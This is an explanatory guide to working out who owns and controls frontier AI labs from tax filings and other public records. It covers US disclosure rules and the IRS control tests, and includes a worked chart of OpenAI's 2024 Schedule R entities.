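# Who owns and controls frontier AI labs: reconstructing company structures from tax filings and other public records

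## What ownership and control mean, and what a private AI company must disclose

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest capability available. In the United States the leading ones are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google, Meta and SpaceX, which runs the chatbot Grok. Each has a board of directors that hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, so whoever can replace the board ultimately controls what the lab does, including what it does about safety. For years it was hard for the public to find out who had that power at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the firm that built Grok, because all three were private companies as they grew, and a private company in the United States has to publish almost nothing about its owners.

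In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. The board governed a charity. *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024) described the arrangement at the time as a nonprofit that controlled for-profit subsidiaries. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to the business but had no seat on the board, so identifying the largest investor would not have shown who controlled OpenAI.

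### Owning, voting and controlling

In everyday speech, owning a company covers several separate rights. An economic interest is a right to share in an entity's profits or value. A vote is a right to take part in its decisions, especially the choice of directors. Control is the power to decide what the entity does, which in practice means the power to appoint and remove the people who run it. In a corporation with one kind of share, someone with 30% of the shares gets 30% of any dividend and casts 30% of the votes. But a company's founding documents can legally give most of the profits to one group and most of the votes to another.

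Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026, is a current case. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), its seven co-founders hold, through a company they own, a single share with 50.1% of the vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another single share, which elects four of the seven directors. Neither share's voting power measures its holder's claim on the profits. Members of the public can now buy ordinary shares, but they cannot outvote either holder.

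A veto is a weaker power than control. Investors in private companies often negotiate the right to refuse a sale of the business or an issue of new shares. This right lets them block a decision but not make one. Readers can easily mistake it for control when journalists write that an investor "has a say".

In its strict sense, a "beneficial owner" is the human being who ultimately owns or controls an entity, behind any companies in between. US securities rules instead define a beneficial owner as anyone with the power to vote or sell a share, which can be a bank or an investment fund. The beneficial owner named in a stock market filing may therefore be another company rather than a human being.

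### The kinds of entity in a chain

A charity has no owners. In the United States it is usually a nonprofit corporation with a tax exemption, and it may not pay out its surplus to insiders. Its directors often choose their own successors, so a search for who ultimately controls a company can end at a board that no outsider elects. Such a board still has legal duties. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, told Beaty that when a charity and a for-profit partner conflict, the charitable purpose must always take precedence, and that the board is responsible for enforcing this first, followed by regulators and the court.

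A limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible than a corporation. Its owners, called members, sign a private contract (the operating agreement) that sets out who manages the company and who gets the profits. Often one member, the managing member, runs the company, regardless of how much capital it has put in. A limited partnership is similar. A general partner runs it, while limited partners put in money, share in the profits and stay out of management. A holding company is any company whose main business is owning other companies. It can be a corporation, an LLC or a partnership.

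A public benefit corporation (PBC), a form popular among AI labs, is a for-profit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this purpose is written into the company's certificate and that directors may also consider the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. PBC status does not change who elects the directors, so it is not evidence of who controls the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the form permits directors to balance these interests but does not make them directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders. Anthropic gave this gap as its reason for adding a trust.

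### An invented chain, with numbers

Suppose a charity, the Harbor Foundation, owns all of Harbor Management LLC. Harbor Management is the managing member of Harbor Operating LLC, the company that employs the researchers and sells the product. Harbor Management holds 2% of Harbor Operating's capital, and outside investors hold the other 98%. This structure is a control chain, a series of entities through which one body can decide what another does. It has two links, one from the foundation to Harbor Management and one from Harbor Management to Harbor Operating.

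Ownership multiplies down the chain. The charity's economic interest in the operating company is

100% × 2% = 2%.

If Harbor Operating is worth $10 billion, the charity's part is worth $200 million and the investors' part $9.8 billion. (This assumes that profits follow capital. An operating agreement can divide them differently, for instance by capping what investors may take out.)

Control passes down the chain in full, rather than being multiplied by the ownership percentage at each step. The charity owns all of Harbor Management, so its board appoints the people who run it. Harbor Management runs Harbor Operating because the operating agreement makes it the managing member. If the charity's board wants a product withdrawn, it instructs Harbor Management to withdraw it, and the investors who hold 98% of the capital have no vote.

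As an owner sells its stake, its economic interest shrinks gradually, but it tends to lose control all at once. In Harbor Management, each unit carries one vote and a majority appoints the managers. If the charity sells 40% of Harbor Management, its economic interest in the operating company falls from 2% to 60% × 2% = 1.2%, and its control doesn't change. If it sells 60% instead, its interest falls to 0.8%, only 0.4 percentage points lower, but it can lose the power to direct a $10 billion company.

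The same thing happens in chains of ordinary corporations. Let company A own 60% of company B, and let B own 60% of company C, with one vote per share throughout. A's economic interest in C is

60% × 60% = 36%.

Outsiders own the other 64%. C's minority shareholders hold 40% directly, and B's minority shareholders hold 24% through B. But A elects B's board, which casts 60% of the votes at C, so A chooses C's directors with little more than a third of C's value. Adding a third company, 60% owned by C, would reduce A's interest at the bottom of the chain to 21.6%. With five such links, A's interest would be under 8%, but it would still control the company at the bottom.

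To calculate an owner's economic interest, a researcher multiplies the percentages along each path and adds up the paths. If the Harbor Foundation also bought 10% of Harbor Operating directly, its total would be 10% + 2% = 12%. Control requires that the upper entity at every link can choose who runs the lower one. If one link fails this test, large percentages at the other links don't make up for it. If B owned only 40% of C and one rival held the remaining 60%, A would keep a 24% economic interest in C but have no control over it.

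All of this depends on terms that a percentage cannot show. For example, Harbor's operating agreement might let members with two thirds of the capital dismiss the managing member. The investors could then remove Harbor Management whenever they agreed among themselves, and a chart labeling that link "manages" would be accurate but misleading. Similarly, C's certificate might reserve two board seats for a particular class of shares.

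Control of this kind can also be worth a lot of money, separately from the economic interest. When OpenAI was considering a change of structure in 2024, Beaty asked what its charity should receive for giving up control of the for-profit subsidiaries. In the Harbor case, $200 million would be the price of the 2% alone and would include nothing for the right to run the company.

### What different companies must publish

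How much the public can learn about who owns and controls an AI lab depends heavily on the legal type of each entity in the ownership chain. US disclosure rules are meant to protect investors in public markets and the public's stake in charities, so they mostly don't cover a private company with private investors.

A listed company, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, must publish an annual report with a list of its subsidiaries, though it may leave out minor ones. It must also publish its charter and a yearly table of the shares held by its directors, its top executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a voting class. Large holders must file their own notices. Most of this disclosure begins before the shares start trading, with a registration statement called an S-1. Anthropic published its S-1 in October 2026, and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable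 Catastrophic AI Incident* lists five classes of shares from it, with the voting rights of each.

A company can file an S-1 confidentially while it decides whether to go public. It must publish the filing only if it goes ahead, at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. OpenAI filed an S-1 confidentially in June 2026 (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*), so the filing itself disclosed nothing publicly about OpenAI's owners. The company said at the time that going public "may be a while".

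Research on a private company usually starts in Delaware, where many US companies are legally based. The state keeps a founding certificate for each one. A corporation's certificate gives its name, its registered agent (the local address for legal papers) and the classes of shares it may issue, with their rights. It sometimes shows that a special class elects directors, but not who holds that class. An LLC's certificate may contain little more than a name and an agent, while the operating agreement, which sets out who controls the company, is kept private. A public benefit corporation (PBC) must report to its stockholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but Delaware does not require it to share the report with anyone else.

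A private company that sells securities under certain exemptions from registration files a Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission. This short notice includes the size of the sale and the names of executives, directors and promoters, but no list of owners. Some companies raise money under another exemption and don't file a Form D.

A charity must disclose much more than a private company. Most tax-exempt organizations must file an annual return, Form 990, and show it to anyone who asks. The return covers the charity's directors, finances and related organizations.

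| Entity | What the public can obtain | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Listed company | Annual report, list of subsidiaries, charter, large shareholders | Small shareholders, minor subsidiaries |
| Private Delaware corporation | Certificate with share classes and rights; sometimes a Form D | Who holds the shares |
| Private Delaware LLC | Certificate with name and agent; sometimes a Form D | Members, often the manager, the operating agreement |
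| Private Delaware limited partnership | Certificate with the general partner's name; sometimes a Form D | Limited partners, the partnership agreement |
| Charity | Form 990, with directors, finances and related organizations | Most donors' names, co-owners of its subsidiaries |

When a chain of ownership or control runs through several kinds of entity, the one that discloses the least limits how much of the chain the public can see. For example, an LLC between two well-documented companies is enough to hide the terms on which one controls the other.

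### The federal register of owners

For a time, it seemed that a federal register might identify these owners. Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous shell companies. It required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury. The Act used "beneficial owner" in the strict sense, meaning an individual who held at least 25% of a company or exercised substantial control over it. Reporting began in 2024 and covered nearly 33 million companies, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. Companies had to supply each owner's legal name, date of birth, address and a passport or license number, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Removes Duty To Report Beneficial Ownership Under Corporate Transparency Act*.

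The Corporate Transparency Act would have been of little help with AI labs even if it were fully in force. Its register was never open to the public. Pinner (2026), in *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*, describes it as a registry for law enforcement agencies, and the statute limited access to those agencies, certain other authorities and, with a customer's consent, banks. The Act also exempted charities and any "large operating company", meaning one with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million in US revenue and an office in the country. OpenAI and Anthropic met those criteria long ago. The Act could still have covered the small shell companies without staff that founders or groups of investors use to hold shares in a lab.

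The government then withdrew the reporting duty for domestic companies. Courts blocked and revived the duty several times over the winter of 2024–25. In March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce penalties against US citizens or domestic companies, and later that month FinCEN exempted those companies by an interim rule. On August 11, 2026, FinCEN made the exemption permanent, effective three days later, and announced that it would delete the information US persons had already reported. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, only certain companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they need not report their American owners. States opposing the change say in their lawsuit that fewer than 30,000 companies are still covered, down from more than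 32 million, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting*.

The Treasury argues that the rollback will save law-abiding small businesses billions of dollars a year and that indiscriminate collection gave investigators little of high value. In a lawsuit reported by CBS News, two county prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, reply that nobody can know in advance which companies will deserve scrutiny, so the records are useful only if someone collects them beforehand. The states add that a foreign company can avoid the remaining reporting duty by setting up an American subsidiary.

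The Corporate Transparency Act itself is still law, since a federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025 and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision on October 5, 2026. Three weeks later, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption. The case is likely to force the courts to rule on the Act's future, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026). A later administration could also restore reporting, as National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* notes. As of late November 2026, however, US companies have no duty to report their owners to FinCEN. Even if the plaintiffs win everything they ask for, the reports will go into a database that the public cannot search.

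Starting January 1, 2027, the statute in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a developer is large if its annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $500 million, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A privately held developer must list in the statement every person or entity that beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did so in the previous five years.

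For a listed company the threshold rises to 50%, so some lists may name few or no owners. The founders' share at Anthropic carries 50.1% of the vote but is a single share, and the section does not define whether an "interest" means votes or capital. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but the section does not specify whether the list will include the owners' names. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in March 2026, according to Christopher in *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future*, so the ban on operating without a current statement probably matters more than the fine.

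### Why OpenAI is the exception

OpenAI's structure can be studied through its tax returns because its founders set it up as a nonprofit. They incorporated it in Delaware and applied to the Internal Revenue Service for tax-exempt status in September 2016. That status required OpenAI to file Form 990 every year. When it later needed money from investors, it placed its for-profit business under the nonprofit, which then had to list the entities it controlled as related organizations on its return. An ordinary private company could have set up the same LLCs and partnerships without publicly naming any of them.

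None of the other leading US labs has a charity in that position. Google and Meta make the disclosures required of listed companies, and Grok now belongs to SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Neither Anthropic's trust nor its founders' company is a charity with a public tax return.

OpenAI's recapitalization on October 28, 2025 turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and gave its charity ordinary shares in that company. The charity still exists and must still file an annual tax return. The return shows the chain of ownership from the charity's side, but it does not have to list the investors who hold the rest of a subsidiary. Because each return covers a year that has already ended, even the newest one may describe a structure that no longer exists.

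## How to obtain a Form 990 and read it for control

Form 990 is a twelve-page return in numbered parts, and a charity attaches lettered schedules when its answers require them. Much of the return covers finances, and the entries that bear on control are scattered through it. The most useful ones are in Schedule R, the last schedule. Reconstructing a control chain requires the complete return, because online summaries of a charity's finances usually omit the schedules.

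### Getting the return

Both the charity and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must make the completed return public, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). A charity must show its last three years of returns to anyone who visits its main office, and it normally has 30 days to answer a written request for copies. If it posts the returns online, it doesn't have to send copies.

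The IRS has a free search tool for returns and also releases them in bulk. Most researchers start with Nonprofit Explorer, a free database run by the newsroom ProPublica. In January 2026 its page on OpenAI, *Openai Inc*, covered the returns for 2016 through 2024. ProPublica links to PDFs and, for returns that a charity filed electronically, to data files that a researcher can compare across years with a short program. It warns that an amended return may be missing from the page, and that a duplicate download link may mean the charity resubmitted or amended its return. Before relying on a surprising entry, it's worth checking whether the charity later corrected it.

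Searching by employer identification number (EIN), an organization's tax number, is safer than searching by name. OpenAI's charity (EIN 81-0861541) has changed its name. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists it as "OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc", but ProPublica still used the old name two months after that filing.

States are another source. A charity lists the states where it must file a copy of its return on line 17 of Part VI, and for 2024 OpenAI listed California and Delaware. California's attorney general runs an online registry of charities, which often includes the founding documents charities submitted when they registered. State copies can also contain pages that the federal copy lacks. For example, OpenAI's California copy of its 2020 return has a note before the form describing a partnership that must reimburse the charity for certain research expenses.

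Charities with gross receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 may file the shorter Form 990-EZ instead of Form 990. A charity that no longer draws enough of its support from the public can become a private foundation, which must file Form 990-PF. Neither form includes Schedule R, so the most useful part of the record can end when a charity's tax status changes.

### The application for exemption

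A charity's annual returns begin only after it is founded, so a researcher who wants its original plans needs Form 1023, the application for tax exemption. It includes the founding documents and describes the charity's intended activities. The charity must disclose this form too, and the IRS will supply a copy on request.

OpenAI gave its 2016 application to the Associated Press, which reported on it in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, carried by ABC News. In it, OpenAI told the IRS that it had no plans to enter joint ventures with for-profit organizations, that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", and that it would make its research freely available to the public. By the time the article was published, OpenAI had a for-profit subsidiary that investors valued at $157 billion.

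This doesn't show that OpenAI misled the IRS. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer at Venable who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that the application looked typical and that a charity may change its plans later if it reports the changes on its annual returns. He said OpenAI had done so. An OpenAI spokesperson said the mission had stayed the same while the way of pursuing it had evolved.

The application provides a dated starting point for a structure chart. In 2016 the charity had no planned for-profit partner, so the evidence for every entity below it must come from a later document. OpenAI also wrote in the application that it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. ABC News noted that it could become important whether the charity or the business owns that property. A chart of who controls whom won't settle this, because a charity can control a company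 without owning its patents or models.

### Who chooses the board

The place to begin is Part IV, a checklist of yes-or-no questions that determine which schedules the charity must attach. A "Yes" on line 33 means the charity owns a disregarded entity, a single-owner company that the tax system treats as part of its owner. A "Yes" on line 34 means it has at least one related organization, which is any entity that controls the charity, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. If either answer is "Yes" and the copy has no Schedule R, the copy is incomplete.

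Part VI covers governance. On line 1, the charity reports how many voting directors it has and how many are independent. Broadly, the IRS counts a director as independent if they are not a paid employee of the charity or a related organization, do not receive more than $10,000 from those organizations as a contractor (reasonable directors' fees don't count), and are not involved in an insider transaction of the kind reported on Schedule L. This test rules out fewer ties than the everyday meaning of independence would, so a director who owns a small stake in one of the lab's suppliers can still count as independent.

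Lines 6 and 7 matter more for control. The charity uses them to state whether it has members or stockholders, whether anyone outside the board can elect or appoint directors, and whether any decisions need outside approval. If it answers "Yes" to either of the last two questions, which make up line 7, it must explain on Schedule O, the form's free-text pages. The answers show whether the chain of control ends at the board or continues up to somebody who appoints it, and two "No" answers on line 7 are a sworn statement that it ends at the board.

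Three other lines in Part VI are worth checking. On line 3, the charity reports whether it has delegated management to an outside company. On line 4, it reports whether it has made significant changes to its governing documents since the previous return, and it must describe any changes on Schedule O. On line 16, it reports whether it took part in a joint venture with a taxable entity and, if so, whether it has a written policy for protecting its exempt status in such ventures. A researcher can compare the line 16 answers with the plans in the Form 1023.

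### Who pays the officers, and who does business with them

In Part VII, the charity lists every current director and officer, including unpaid ones, along with certain highly paid staff and former insiders. It gives each person's average weekly hours and pay, separately for the charity and for its related organizations. Suppose the charity's president works 5 hours a week for the charity and 35 for a subsidiary, which pays the whole salary. The charity still formally controls the subsidiary, but its president depends on the subsidiary for a living, which is a reason to ask how freely the charity's officers can use their power over it.

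The charity must add Schedule J if anyone in Part VII received more than $150,000 in total or if it lists a former insider there. Schedule J breaks pay down into salary, bonus, deferred pay and benefits. The charity must also disclose whether anyone listed in Part VII took part in an equity-based pay arrangement, meaning pay in shares or pay that depends on their value, and whether it based any pay on revenue or net earnings. The amounts largely follow the taxable wages the employer reported that year, so they may barely reflect a large shareholding that has not yet produced taxable pay. Neither Part VII nor Schedule J lists who owns shares in the subsidiary.

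Schedule L covers dealings between the charity and its insiders, including directors, officers, founders, large donors, their relatives, and companies in which they together hold more than 35%. The charity reports loans, grants, certain business transactions and any "excess benefit" (roughly, an overpayment to an insider). Business transactions are subject to reporting thresholds, such as $100,000 in total payments to one party over the year. ProPublica flags returns that contain such transactions, and its page on OpenAI has this flag for 2016 and 2017. The flag's absence in later years does not rule out insider dealings elsewhere in the group, because in Part IV the charity answers only for transactions to which it was itself a party. If a director's company sells to a separately taxed subsidiary, the sale may not appear on Schedule L.

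### How a charity values its holdings

Part X is the balance sheet. A stake in a private company can appear there as an investment in "other securities", as a "program-related" investment or among "other assets". When one of these lines is at least 5% of total assets, the charity must itemize it on Schedule D. For investments, it must also state how it valued them, for instance at cost or at the year-end market price.

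The balance sheet figures in Part X can differ from market values by several orders of magnitude. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's charity reported total assets of $14.7 million. A year later its interests in the business were worth about $167 billion, more than 11,000 times as much. Of this, $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), which doesn't give its source for the split. The charity's position in the business was recorded at almost no value on the 2024 balance sheet, and the October 2025 recapitalization then gave it ordinary shares. Part X is therefore poor evidence of how large a charity's economic interest is, and it contains nothing about votes.

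### The IRS tests of control

Whether an entity appears on Schedule R depends on how the IRS defines control, and *Instructions for Schedule R (Form 990)* (2024) sets a different test for each kind of entity.

Control of a nonprofit means "the power to remove and replace" a majority of its directors, or to appoint or elect them. A continuing power to veto appointments to a majority of the seats also counts, although a veto would not ordinarily be called control. A parent also controls a nonprofit if a majority of the nonprofit's directors are directors, officers, employees or agents of the parent, even if the parent has no formal right to appoint them.

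For a stock corporation, control means owning "more than 50% of the stock (by voting power or value)". Either measure is enough, so one shareholder with most of the votes and another with most of the value would both control the corporation. A charity with a quarter of a company's value but more than half of its voting power would have to list the company.

A person controls a partnership, or an LLC taxed as one, by owning "more than 50% of the profits interests or capital interests". A person who helps manage the company as a partner or member also controls it if it has no more than three such managers, even when another of them holds more power in practice. The same rule applies to general partners in a limited partnership with three or fewer general partners. So one of three managing members counts as controlling the company even if the other two always outvote it. If there are four managing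 members, none of them counts as controlling it under this rule.

Control can also be indirect, and here the IRS does something that a reader of company charts may not expect. It multiplies percentages. In one of its examples, a charity owns 80% of a corporation, which holds a 60% profits interest in a partnership as a limited partner. The charity's deemed share is

80% × 60% = 48%,

so it does not control the partnership, and the partnership stays off Schedule R. With a 70% interest instead, the share would be 56% and the charity would have to list the partnership, as the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* explains. If the corporation is also one of three general partners, the partnership goes on the schedule at 48% too, because control then runs through management.

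This creates a gap for chains of ordinary corporations. Suppose, as in the previous section, that company A owns 60% of company B, which owns 60% of company C. A chooses C's directors through B. But if A were a charity, its deemed share of C would be 36%, and it could argue that C is not a related organization. The instructions are not entirely clear, because they also include a general rule that a charity controls whatever its controlled entities control. Until this is settled, a company's absence from Schedule R is weak evidence that the charity doesn't control it.

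The ownership rules can also require a charity to list a company but not the intermediary that brings its stake above 50%. In another IRS example, a charity and corporation U each own 40% of corporation V. If the charity owns 40% of U, none of U's shares in V count toward the charity's total, and V is not listed on the schedule. If the charity owns exactly 50% of U, half of those shares count, which raises its total to 40% + 20% = 60%, and V must be listed. U is not listed, because the charity does not own more than 50% of it, so a chart drawn from the schedule alone would omit U.

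### Schedule R, part by part

Part I lists the charity's disregarded entities. Part II lists related organizations that are tax-exempt, Part III those taxed as partnerships, and Part IV those taxed as corporations or trusts. In every part, the charity gives each entity's full name, address, activity, and the state or country whose law governs it, and usually its EIN. A researcher needs the name and state of formation to search company registers and court papers.

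The column headed "direct controlling entity" shows how to link the entities in the chart. If the charity owns one LLC, which in turn owns another, the charity must name the first LLC as the direct controller of the second. A reader can follow these entries from the operating company up to the charity, except where the chain breaks in two cases. When a partnership or corporation is the charity's parent or sister and the charity owns no part of it, the charity may write "N/A" in this column. A disregarded entity that belongs to a related organization also generally counts as part of that organization and needs no entry of its own, so a lab's operating partnership could own a dozen such LLCs without any of them appearing.

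The percentage in Part III is the charity's share of the profits or of the capital, whichever is greater. In Part IV, it is the charity's share of the votes or of the value, whichever is greater. An entry of 30% for a corporation might therefore mean 30% of the votes and 5% of the value, or the reverse, and the rest of the line doesn't show which.

Part V covers transactions between the charity and its related organizations, such as loans, grants, rent and shared employees. On line 1, the charity only checks "Yes" or "No" for each type of transaction. On line 2, it gives names and amounts, mainly for "controlled entities" under section 512(b)(13) of the tax code, which are related organizations that the charity majority-owns. If the charity runs an entity but owns only 2% of it, the entity is related but not "controlled" in this sense, and the charity generally doesn't have to itemize their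 transactions. Part V also excludes transactions with the charity's disregarded entities.

### Entering the 2% chain

In the invented chain from the previous section, the Harbor Foundation owns Harbor Management LLC, which manages Harbor Operating LLC and holds 2% of its capital. Harbor Management has one owner, so it is a disregarded entity and belongs in Part I unless it has chosen to be taxed as a corporation. Harbor Operating has several members, so by default it is a partnership for tax purposes.

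The foundation's 2% stake in Harbor Operating is far below the ownership threshold for controlling a partnership. But Harbor Management is the only managing member, which meets the management test, and an organization that controls a managing member also controls the partnership. Harbor Operating therefore belongs in Part III.

Suppose Harbor Operating had total income of $500 million, and its books show $3 billion in assets and $1 billion in liabilities. The foundation's share of the income is 2% × $500 million = $10 million. Its share of the assets is its capital account, here 2% × $2 billion = $40 million, plus its share of the liabilities, 2% × $1 billion = $20 million, for a total of $60 million.

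| Entry | Harbor Management LLC (Part I) | Harbor Operating LLC (Part III) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct controlling entity | Harbor Foundation | Harbor Management LLC |
| Income | The amount within the foundation's own revenue | $10 million |
| End-of-year assets | The amount within the foundation's own assets | $60 million |
| Disproportionate allocations | No such column | No |
| General or managing partner | No such column | Yes |
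| Percentage ownership | No such column | 2% |

(The "Yes" for managing partner assumes that the foundation answers for Harbor Management, which the tax system treats as part of it.)

A reader can draw both links of the chain from these entries. The "Yes" and the 2% together also show that the foundation's control comes from its role as manager, since its ownership is far too small. The asset figure needs the same caution as Part X, because the $60 million comes from the company's books, while the foundation's 2% would sell for about $200 million. If the operating agreement capped the investors' profits, the foundation might have to answer "Yes" on disproportionate allocations. A reader would then know that profits don't follow capital, but wouldn't know the formula.

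If the foundation sells 60% of Harbor Management in June and keeps no role in running it, both companies still appear on that year's return, because an organization is related if it met the test at any time during the tax year. Both can be missing from the next return. Schedule R does not require the foundation to explain why, and only a reader who compares the two years would notice.

### What a charity does not have to report

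The Harbor return doesn't show who owns the other 98%. A charity also doesn't have to describe a subsidiary's classes of shares or units, list the votes each class carries, or attach the subsidiary's operating agreement. Agreements among investors to vote together stay private, as does any clause that lets them dismiss the manager or block a sale. The charity must say on line 19 of Part VI whether it makes its own governing documents public, but it may answer that it does not.

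A Form 990 may not show that a second manager exists. If Harbor Operating had two managing members, one of them chosen by the investors, the foundation could make the same entries as in the table above. In the IRS example with three general partners, the charity does not have to list the other two because they are not its related organizations. A "direct controlling entity" is therefore a party that meets an IRS test, but it may not make decisions alone. Court papers and securities filings can sometimes fill such gaps because filers must provide different information in them.

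### How old the information is, and who checks it

A charity's return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after its tax year ends, which is May 15 for a charity that uses the calendar year. It can get an automatic six-month extension, to November 15, by filing a short form. In 2025, November 15 fell on a Saturday, and OpenAI signed its 2024 return the following Monday, November 17. A change made in early January 2024 would therefore have taken more than 22 months to become public through this return, and a change made in late December would have taken more than 10.

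The date a return was signed can confuse a reader. OpenAI signed its 2024 return three weeks after completing its recapitalization, so the return gives the charity's new name but describes the old structure. The first tax filing to cover the new structure came to public notice in early December 2026, more than 13 months after the recapitalization, when TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item, reported the filing's figure for assets at the end of 2025.

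Redaction is a smaller problem than delay. The public copy normally omits donors' names and addresses from Schedule B, the list of contributors, and the IRS can withhold trade secrets from an exemption application. Apart from such exceptions, the charity may not black out entries. The IRS warns charities to leave out social security numbers because, in most cases, neither the charity nor the IRS may remove them before publication.

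Nobody routinely verifies the entries on Schedule R. The IRS's filing system rejects some returns with missing parts, but the agency examines well under 1% of exempt organizations' returns in a typical year. Not every charity has to have an outside audit, either. On its Form 990 for 2024, OpenAI's charity reported that it had no independently audited financial statements, separate or consolidated.

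An officer signs the return under penalties of perjury and has reason to be careful, because willfully signing a false one is a felony with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. A charity with gross receipts above roughly $1.3 million pays a little over $100 for each day that its return is late or incomplete, up to a cap of somewhat more than $60,000, unless it shows reasonable cause. That penalty is trivial for an organization with OpenAI's resources, but a charity that files nothing for three years in a row faces a more serious consequence, the automatic loss of its tax exemption.

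Honest mistakes are probably more common than lies. The tests of control are technical, and a preparer who misreads them can leave out an entity or name the wrong direct controller. Comparing the same line across several years is an easy way to catch these mistakes.

### What the form is good for

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cautioned that the tax forms don't capture OpenAI's activities well, or how far those activities serve its charitable mission (*OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, Associated Press via WTOP, March 2026). He wrote that people tend to look at the finances, but that it is equally important to ask whether the product serves humanity as the founders envisioned.

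OpenAI's charity reported $51 million in expenses for 2018 and $3.3 million for 2019, the year OpenAI created its for-profit business. The work had moved into entities whose spending doesn't appear in the charity's totals, so someone who read only the return might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had nearly shut down. Form 990 works best for an organization that runs its own programs, such as a food bank, but OpenAI's most consequential work takes place in companies below the charity.

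His criticism applies less to control, because a researcher can learn whether the charity has the power to direct the business without measuring how well it uses that power. Schedule R lists entities the public might not otherwise know about, with a sworn answer about which one directly controls which.

It is also useful to compare returns from different years, because the charity answers nearly the same questions each time. A new entity on Schedule R, or a changed answer about who elects the directors, shows roughly when a change happened and gives a researcher something specific to ask the charity about. In *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, describes noticing in the return for 2024 that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement.

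## Worked example: OpenAI's return for 2024

Sam Altman signed the charity's return for 2024 on November 17, 2025, as its director, president and chief executive. On Schedule R, OpenAI lists 13 entities below the charity, which is enough to chart the group as it stood in 2024. The recapitalization had replaced this structure by the time Altman signed, but the later changes are hard to understand without the chart.

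### From Schedule R to a chart

Part I, which covers disregarded entities, has one entry, OpenAI GP LLC, and lists the OpenAI Foundation as its direct controlling entity. A company can appear in Part I only if the charity owns all of it, so this is the firmest link in the chart.

Part III lists three companies taxed as partnerships: OpenAI Holdings LLC, OpenAI Global LLC and Aestas LLC. All three have a "Yes" in the column for general or managing partner. Their direct controlling entity is OpenAI GP LLC, so they go one level below it. These three links should be labeled "manages", because nothing in Part III shows that the charity owns much of the companies.

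The second of these entries reads "OpenAI Global LLC & Disregarded SMLLC". SMLLC stands for single-member LLC, so OpenAI Global apparently owned all of another company, which the charity did not name. The schedule lists no separate address or tax number for this company. It could be a minor shell or the company that employs the researchers.

Part IV has nine corporations. One of them, OpenAI LLC, is there because an LLC can choose to be taxed as a corporation, and its direct controlling entity is OpenAI GP LLC. OAI Corporation has OpenAI Holdings LLC as its controller. The other seven all have OpenAI LLC. Putting the three parts together gives this:

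- OpenAI Foundation (the charity)
  - OpenAI GP LLC
    - OpenAI Holdings LLC
      - OAI Corporation
    - OpenAI Global LLC (with an unnamed single-member LLC)
    - Aestas LLC
    - OpenAI LLC
      - OpenAI International Inc
      - OpenAI Ireland Limited
      - OAI Singapore Pte Ltd
      - OpenAI France SAS
      - OpenAI Japan Ltd
      - OpenAI UK Ltd
      - Summerlight Technologies Ltd

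The entities at the top of the list are structured like the invented Harbor chain. A charity owns all of a small company, which manages the larger ones.

The code "CA" is easy to misread when copying legal domiciles onto the chart, because it means California for a US company and Canada for a foreign one. Summerlight Technologies has the code "CA" and an address in Toronto, so it is presumably Canadian. OpenAI International has the same code but an address in San Francisco.

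The chart is a neat tree partly because Schedule R has room for only one direct controlling entity per line. In practice, two companies may each own part of a third. For example, OpenAI Holdings could own a large part of OpenAI Global, and Schedule R would look the same.

Schedule R also doesn't identify the company that builds and sells ChatGPT, because the charity described the primary activity of all 13 entities as "Research and Technology". In Part V of its return for 2023, the charity reported that it had leased facilities or equipment worth $2,426,005 to OpenAI Global and its unnamed subsidiary, and that they had reimbursed it for $535,966 of expenses. A company that needs that much office space or equipment is probably the one that builds and sells ChatGPT, but these amounts cover two companies, and the charity gave no such amounts for 2024.

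### What the columns don't show

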